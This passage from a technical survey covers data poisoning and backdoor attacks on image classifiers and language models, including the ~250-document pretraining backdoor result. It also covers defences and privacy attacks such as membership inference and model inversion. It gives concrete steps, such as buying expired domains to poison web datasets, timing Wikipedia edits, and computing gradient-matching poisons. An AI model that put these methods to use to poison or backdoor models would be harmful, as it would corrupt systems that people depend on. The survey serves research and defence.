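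Label flips are much more effective when they all change one class to the same other class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) changed 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", which was 0.5% of all labels but roughly one in six of the truck labels. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points.

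### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer adds copies of some training images, each with a small mark and a wrong label chosen by the trainer. Because the mark always appears with the trainer's label, the network easily learns to associate the two. It also learns the real task from the unmarked images, so it passes the customer's accuracy test.

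In the first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. For every pair of true digit and attacker's label, the network gave at least 99.9% of marked digits the attacker's label, while its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some of the network's filters learned to respond specifically to the trigger.

They then used a traffic sign detector, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note.

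| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb trigger, a drop that a careful customer could notice. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign this way. Unlike the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the note needed no computed pattern, because the network had already learned to respond to it.

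The backdoor partly survived further training. After the researchers retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs, the network's accuracy was 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A customer who downloads a pre-trained network and adapts it can therefore inherit a backdoor without training on any poisoned data.

### Why correct labels don't make data safe

Anyone who looked at the training images in *BadNets* could see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" was wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can do without wrong labels. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and look for an image x that minimises

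‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of values that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's internal features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The constant β sets the balance.

A person who sees the resulting image correctly labels it "dog", but its features lie among those of fish. To fit the label, training moves the decision boundary until that region counts as "dog". The target fish has almost the same features, so the model classifies it as a dog too. This method is called feature collision.

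Researchers tested a poisoning attack on a pre-trained network, retraining only the final layer on 1,800 clean photographs and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried and lowered test accuracy from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the network's frozen weights. The final layer also had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could always fit the poison.

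The attack is much harder when training can change all the layers. Training then adjusts the earlier layers so that the poison's features move back among those of dogs, while the fish's features stay where they were. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target image blended in. This got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time.

Correct labels don't protect a model, because people label what they see, while training can use any pattern that helps fit the label. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from perturbations people can hardly see, and clean-label poisons exploit this ability. Checking images by eye therefore helps little. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered an image but kept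 its label.

The problem also affects spam filters. The messages that ruined SpamBayes really were spam. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks on a spam classifier that only delete or duplicate genuine training messages, so an attacker may not need to write anything new.

### Imitating the gradient of a wrong label

The simplest way to make a network misclassify one image is to add that image to the training set with the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues asked how an attacker could get the same effect from correctly labelled images. Training follows gradients, so the poisons only have to push the weights in the direction in which the mislabelled image would have pushed them. The method, called gradient matching, minimises

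mismatch = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ × ‖h‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label, and h is the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their correct labels. The mismatch is zero when g and h point the same way. For example, it is zero if g is (3, 4) and h is (0.6, 0.8), although h is a fifth as long as g. The attack ignores length because the size of the gradients varies widely during training.

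If the directions agree, the ordinary steps that lower the loss on the poisons also lower the loss on the target with the wrong label. The attacker computes the poisons as follows:

1. Train or download a clean network and hold its weights fixed.
2. Choose some training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for.
3. Adjust their pixels in small steps to reduce the mismatch, keeping every change within the perturbation budget.
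4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the set with the lowest mismatch.

This avoids working through the victim's training run, but the victim's network will pass through different weights from the attacker's, and the gradients may no longer agree at those weights. In one test, the agreement stayed positive throughout training.

The attack was the first of its kind to work on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a training set of over a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps caused a newly trained ResNet-18 to give the target image the attacker's label 80% of the time. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days with *MetaPoison*.

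The attacker must also allow for how victims prepare their data. Most image networks train on randomly shifted and cropped copies of images, which can disrupt the pattern the attacker computed. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, random shifting and cropping cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poisons. The attack was less reliable against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service. In a test on one target with a larger budget of 32/255, the service ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs.

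### Which methods still work

In 2026, Han and colleagues tested several clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and no defence in place. The ranges for the first three attacks cover perturbation budgets from 8/255 to 22/255, and the last row covers four backdoor attacks.

| Attack | Victim's training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Adapts a pre-trained network | 15–35% |
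| Bullseye polytope | Adapts a pre-trained network | 95–100% |
| Gradient matching | Trains from scratch | 75–100% |
| Clean-label backdoors | Trains from scratch | 90–94% |

In later tests, feature collision did far worse than in the original experiment, which had only two classes, even in the setting that suits it. A 2020 benchmark measured success rates of 0% to 3% against networks trained from scratch. Bullseye polytope, a successor to feature collision, places the poisons around the target in feature space instead of trying to put each one on top of it, and works almost every time.

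Gradient matching still works, but its success varies by target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to try to make networks classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 cases, but in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them. The average success rate was 47% for planes that networks trained on clean data classified correctly throughout training, and 94% for the planes they most often got wrong. Poisoning would therefore change a model's decision more easily for a borderline applicant than for one it confidently rejects.

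*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) measured a success rate of only 35% for gradient matching over 100 runs, with 1.1% of the data poisoned. The tests differ in their targets and training settings, so no single number describes how dangerous the attack is.

*BadNets*-style backdoors remain effective on simple classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer put a white square in the corner of 5% to 20% of their training images. The backdoor worked on 96.7% to 100% of test images with the square for all three types of classifier, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points. The random forest, which had resisted label flipping best, was among the most vulnerable to the backdoor, which worked at least 99% of the time.

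Vision transformers seem to need more poisoned data for a backdoor to work. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a *BadNets* attack with 1% poisoned images failed on two smaller transformers, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. They were adapting networks already trained on clean data, which may have made the backdoor harder to install. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined several kinds of backdoor in a larger transformer and found that, with 1% of the images poisoned, some worked only about 40% to 70% of the time.

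## How little poison is enough and what defences catch

The smallest share of poisoned data in the experiments above was 0.05%. In a dataset of 400 million web images, that would be 200,000. Most poisoning research has assumed that an attacker can get their records into the training set.

### Getting data into a web-scale training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to poison such a dataset. The first is to buy expired domains. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone who buys one can put new images at the listed addresses, although they can't change the captions. In 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images,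 for $60 a year.

The researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of the dataset. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, then trained a model to match images with text. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains to see whether people still downloaded the ten datasets they studied, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

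The second method targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied. Even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later, the snapshot still contains it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They made no edits, and expect that a real attacker would poison fewer articles because of bans and limits on editing.

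Both methods have partial remedies. A dataset's publisher can list each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that users can discard altered images. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But websites also resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, which changes the hashes too. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images that were still available.

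Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Such defences don't work for ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original version and no moderators.

### A fixed number of documents

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Later stages use smaller datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%.

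Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

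The backdoor was harmless and would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse.

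They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if success required 0.1% of the training data.

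| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

One person can easily publish 250 poisoned documents, and a larger dataset draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put them. Larger datasets would protect larger models if success depended on the poisoned share of the data, because few attackers could publish 155,000 documents and get them all collected.

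Training on 20 times more clean text doesn't weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the poison's smaller share of the training data. Another likely reason is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text, so clean documents do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

The pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000,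 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number still depends on how the victim trains. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that batch size can matter too, in an experiment that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, again with German answers as the backdoor. The backdoor never worked in nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64. It worked in all three runs with batches of 256, but its highest success rate in each run ranged from only 2% to 24% of prompts with the trigger.

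The same paper reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect, so a low percentage of poisoned data does not make a model safe. But the type of clean data matters. Most of the clean examples in these experiments were sequences of numbers, and when the researchers replaced all of them with general instructions, the backdoor did not appear.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

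Souly and colleagues did not show that an attacker could plant a working backdoor in a finished chatbot. Their backdoors triggered simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching languages, and a more complex one might require more poisoned examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Developers also train a model further after pretraining, which may remove a backdoor.

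The evidence on later training is mixed. More pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. Brief fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much better, reducing the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so precisely.

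Souly and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, both from 2024. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although they planted theirs after pretraining.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through three later stages: training on example answers, training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning. The models' task was to turn requests into computer commands. On the main test without triggers, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output after any of these stages, and they were as capable as clean models. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, so the study doesn't show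 whether a few hundred documents would be enough.

### Misinformation without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone, without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

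The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have missed the problem. The researchers also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. Their hospital, NYU Langone, reports that the defence caught 91.9% of harmful output in a simulation. This kind of check works however the falsehood got into the model, but the detection rate doesn't measure how often it flags correct statements.

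For falsehoods like these, the share of poisoned data seems to matter more than it does for backdoors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested public discussions written to favour one of two competing names. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred that name.

| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction training |
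|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

A likely explanation is that clean text mentions both names and so competes with the poison, whereas it does not contain a backdoor's trigger. Instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

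### Deliberate campaigns

Some people now try to poison AI models openly. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that started in January 2026. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They offer website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' web crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code.

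There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has affected any model. Landymore wrote that, when it started, it was unclear how many site owners would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the code. The 250-document result is a poor guide to whether Poison Fountain will work, because that attack only taught models one response to one rare phrase. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and has to outweigh all the working code in the training data.

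A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to repeat a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a false claim from the pages it retrieves, so this doesn't show that the groups changed a trained model. A medical review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, argues that for tools that retrieve documents, malicious instructions in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

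### Filtering out unusual records

The simplest defence is to delete outliers before training. In the earlier example with two class means, ten poisoned points at 20 raised the error rate on class B from 2.3% to about 14%. Suppose the defender deletes every point more than 3 away from its class's median. The attacker can still get ten points past this filter by putting them at 3, but they raise the error rate only to 3.1%, because the filter limits the damage each point can do.

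Filtering is much less useful against backdoors, because a poisoned image can look ordinary. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried to find poisoned CIFAR-10 images by statistically analysing their pixels, but clean photographs vary so much that a small added mark didn't stand out.

Text filters have a similar problem. A filter for improbable strings of tokens would probably catch the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, but it can also remove a lot of harmless material, because genuine web text is full of oddities. It would probably miss fluent misinformation. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give chosen responses to certain prompts. Neither the prompts nor the responses appear in the training data, so a filter that searches for them would find nothing.

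### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues had more success when they analysed the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the internal features of all the training examples with that label and subtract their average.
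3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. A defence often removed all the poisoned images, and a network retrained on the remaining images misclassified triggered images at nearly the same rate as one trained on clean data.

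The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, because the method deletes one and a half times that number from every class. It also becomes less reliable as the poisoned share shrinks. Let p be the poisoned share of a class and σ² the largest variance of the features in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

squared distance between their averages ≥ 6σ² / p

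The averages must be about 8σ apart if p is 10%, and 24σ apart if p is 1%. For 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, the distance would be roughly 1,900σ. The method can work at smaller distances than the proof requires, but the guarantee is of little use against an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents.

An attacker can also prevent the separation, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) did with poisoned images whose internal features overlap with those of clean images in the same class. Each test used 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence deleted 135. Deleting 135 at random would have caught about 17 of the poisoned images. The defence caught none of them for most pairs of classes, and nearly half for one pair. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the defence to models trained on computer code, where backdoors worked every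 time with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise the poison. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents, so inserting a record doesn't move any others and affects only one model's vote.

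Suppose 1,000 models vote on a loan application, with 620 for "will repay" and 380 for "will default". The attacker does the most damage by turning a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After 119 inserted records, the result is at worst 501 to 499, and "will repay" still wins. One more record could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle the other way. The prediction is therefore certified against

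(620 − 380 − 1) / 2 = 119.5, rounded down to 119 inserted records

The certificate holds for any records the attacker writes, and also for deletions. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the same vote is certified against 59 altered records. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data. Differential privacy also limits the influence of each record.

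Each model, however, learns from very little data. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts would leave 50 photographs for each model, or about five per class. More parts allow a larger lead in the vote, but they also make the models less accurate, so the models agree less often. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. For CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, far fewer than the 250 used in the backdoor that Tran and colleagues studied.

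The defence does better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and ignore the labels outside its own part. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flipped labels.

Later work gets larger certificates from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and trains each model on several of them, some of which other models also use. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which all the models choose between the two leading labels. If three labels get 450, 300 and 250 votes in the first round, the 250 models that voted for the third label must now choose one of the other two, which can widen the winner's lead.

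Neither change makes voting practical for large language models. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, the basic method needs a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest experiment among them would leave each model with about half a billion, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in that study.

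## How robust training affects leakage of training data

Voting over separate parts of the data limits how much any one record can affect a model. Adversarial training tends to increase that effect, because it makes the model fit a whole neighbourhood around every training record. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) argued in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that this makes membership inference easier.

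### Why training records stand out

Adversarial training can enforce stable predictions only around the training inputs, and this stability may not carry over to new inputs. An attacker can exploit this by perturbing a record and checking whether the model still confidently predicts the true label. If it does, the record was probably in the training set.

The CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues shows how large the difference can be.

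| Network | Training images | Test images | Training images under attack | Test images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | over 99% | 87% | 96% | 47% |

An attacker could guess that an image was in the training set whenever the robust network still classifies the perturbed image correctly. This rule would flag 96% of members and wrongly flag 47% of non-members, so it would be right about 75% of the time if half the candidates are members. With unperturbed images, it would be right only 56% of the time.

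Song and colleagues also measured how much individual training images affect each network. They left out 60 images, ten at a time, and retrained. Leaving out an image generally changed the robust network's confidence on that image more than the ordinary network's.

### The 2019 measurements

Song and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Yale Face (photographs of 38 people in varying light). Three of the defences, including TRADES and the method of Madry and colleagues, train on attacked images. The other three minimise a proven upper limit on the loss within the budget.

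They reported the results as membership advantage, which rescales the attack's accuracy so that random guessing scores zero:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

When half the candidates are members, an attack's membership inference advantage equals its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The best attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 75.67%, which gives an advantage of 2 × (0.7567 − 0.5) = 51.3%. For the ordinary network, the accuracy was 57.43% and the advantage 14.9%, so robust training multiplied the advantage by about 3.5.

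The largest increase came from one of the provable defences on Yale Face, which raised the advantage from 11.7% to 52.1%, a factor of 4.5. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the provable defences reduced leakage. Attacks on those networks were right at most 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary network. The defended networks fitted their training data poorly, with training accuracy between 75% and 90%, so their training records were harder to tell apart from other records.

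Leakage also grew with the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 66.5% of the time with a budget of 2/255, 72.4% with 4/255 and 75.7% with 8/255.

These figures are average accuracies, which can hide whether an attack identifies anyone reliably. They also depend on the choice of attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) retested two privacy defences that had reportedly limited attack accuracy to between 50% and 52%. Simple attacks that compared the model's output with a separate threshold for each class reached 59% to 74%.

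### Comparing a model with reference models

A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some records are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by estimating what the loss would be in each case. Their attack trains many reference models, also known as shadow models, and works as follows:

1. Train the reference models on random samples from the same population, so that half of them include the record in question.
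2. Find the probability p that each model gives to the record's true label, and convert it to the score ln(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Compute the same score for the target model, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.

Suppose the lender's model gives two applicants a 97% probability for their true labels, a score of 3.48. Reference models give the first applicant, who is unusual, an average score of 4 if they trained on her record and 1 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Her score is therefore about 19 times more likely if she was in the training set. For the second applicant, who is typical, the averages are 4 and 3.5, with the same standard deviation. His score is 0.87 times as likely if he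 was in the training set, which is almost no evidence either way. An attack that used only the loss would treat the two applicants alike.

With 256 reference models, the attack identified 8.4% of the members of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack needs a lot of computation and data similar to the target's. A version that needs less computation trains its reference models in advance, without the records in question, and had a true-positive rate at most 20% lower.

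### Whether the 2019 result holds

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, ran this stronger attack on adversarially trained networks. For each training method, they trained 128 networks on about 30,000 images apiece. The table shows robust accuracy and the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weight perturbation extends adversarial training so that the network also tolerates small changes to its weights.

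| Training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members identified, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members identified, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Madry's method | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| Madry's method with weight perturbation | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

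Every kind of adversarial training leaked more than ordinary training, so the main result from 2019 holds. The same was true for photographs of house numbers. But adding weight perturbation made the networks more robust on both CIFAR datasets and also reduced leakage. The remaining difference in leakage between Madry's method and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between networks.

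A likely reason is that these networks fit their training images less closely. On CIFAR-100, adding weight perturbation to Madry's method reduced training accuracy from 99.5% to 85.3%, while accuracy on clean test images rose from 51.3% to 54.4%. This is consistent with what Song and colleagues saw on Fashion-MNIST.

Li and colleagues also looked at which records adversarial training makes easier to identify as training data. A typical photograph of a raccoon, which was hard to identify under ordinary training, became easier to identify. Adversarial training made little difference to an unusual photograph of a camel that was already exposed. The extra leakage may therefore mostly affect people whose records would otherwise have been hard to identify.

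Some of the leakage is avoidable. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) added a penalty to adversarial training for variation in the loss within each batch. The penalty targets high-loss records, which networks tend to memorise individually. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of members identified from 20.3% to 12.4%, while robust accuracy fell only from 36.0% to 35.0%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the share only from 67.2% to 64.7%.

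How much an attacker learns also depends on what share of the candidate records were in the training set. At the rates Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, if only one candidate in 100 was a member, about 71% of the records flagged as members would be members for the network trained with Madry's method, compared with 45% for the ordinary network. If half the candidates were members, both figures would be about 99%.

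In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually overstate the threat by assuming that half the candidates are members. Researchers also usually set the attack's threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider doesn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues set it using reference models instead, the false-positive rate often differed from the intended value. The records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed considerably from one training run to the next. They tested ordinary models, so their results don't show how much these problems would hinder an attack on a robust one.

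### Reconstructing a face

Unlike membership inference, model inversion does not require the attacker to start with a record to test. In the standard attack on face-recognition networks, the attacker has the target network's weights and a generator, a second network trained on other faces that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. The attacker uses the target's gradient to adjust the numbers until the target assigns high confidence to a particular person. The reconstruction rate is the share of portraits that an independent face classifier, the evaluator, matches to the right person.

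Designers of privacy defences have often assumed that networks leak training data because they store too much information about their training images. Torp and colleagues tested this assumption in three experiments.

One test used a standard measure of statistical dependence between the training images and a network's internal features. A defence called TL-DMI, which limits how many of the network's weights learn from the private photographs, cut an attack's reconstruction rate from 88.2% to 19.0%, but the dependence at the first layer measured was about 71.7 with or without it. Another defence, tuned to push the dependence down to 2.2, still let the attack reconstruct 81.5% of the faces.

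In the second experiment, the network trained on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise which label went with which photograph. It learned 99.6% of the training labels and got 0.1% of test images right. Model inversion failed completely because each shuffled class mixed photographs of many people and had no single face to recover. But one kind of leakage can occur without the other, since anyone could identify this network's training records almost perfectly by checking whether it gave them their shuffled labels.

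The third experiment deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training photograph, keeping those most useful for telling people apart. The network still had 91.0% clean accuracy, and the attack reconstructed 59.2% of the faces. The attack reconstructed 63.4% from an ordinary network whose training was stopped early, at 91.7% clean accuracy. Deleting most of each photograph therefore gave almost no protection beyond the effect of lower accuracy. The network can't have memorised the deleted pixels, so the remaining ones evidently held enough information about each face to guide a generator already trained on faces.

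### Readable features

Torp and colleagues propose that inversion depends on which features a network uses. Robust features, such as the shape of a face, are visible to people, so a portrait that matches them looks like the person. Non-robust features can identify someone in a photograph without revealing to an attacker anything visible about their face.

If so, a defence that prevents reconstruction should make a network easier to fool, and the defences the researchers tested did. The table shows results for FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. All the networks had 0% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, so the researchers used budgets smaller than a single brightness step.

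| Defence | Reconstruction rate | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |

A formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three tiny perturbation budgets accounted for about 95% of the variation in reconstruction rate across 18 networks (R² = 0.95). Clean accuracy added almost no predictive power beyond robust accuracy.

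A correlation doesn't show that non-robust features cause the privacy, so Torp and colleagues changed the features directly. Their method, anti-adversarial training, perturbs each training image towards a randomly chosen wrong label and rewards the network for giving that label:

loss = loss(x, y) + λ × loss(x + δ, y′)

Here y is the true label, y′ is the wrong one and δ is the perturbation towards y′. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary photographs. The second encourages it to follow the perturbation and ignore the visible face, much as Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from images of dogs labelled "cat". The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

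They trained ten networks, using the second term in five chosen at random. The term cut the average reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the term was the only planned difference between the two groups. However, the networks trained with the term are easier to fool with adversarial examples.

### Stronger attacks and a different evaluator

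The formula failed for defences that work by disrupting the gradients the attack follows, and Torp and colleagues concluded that such defences escape the trade-off between privacy and robustness. Three months later, the same group found that many of these defences had mostly been blocking one particular attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger. The table shows reconstruction rates on FaceScrub.

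| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
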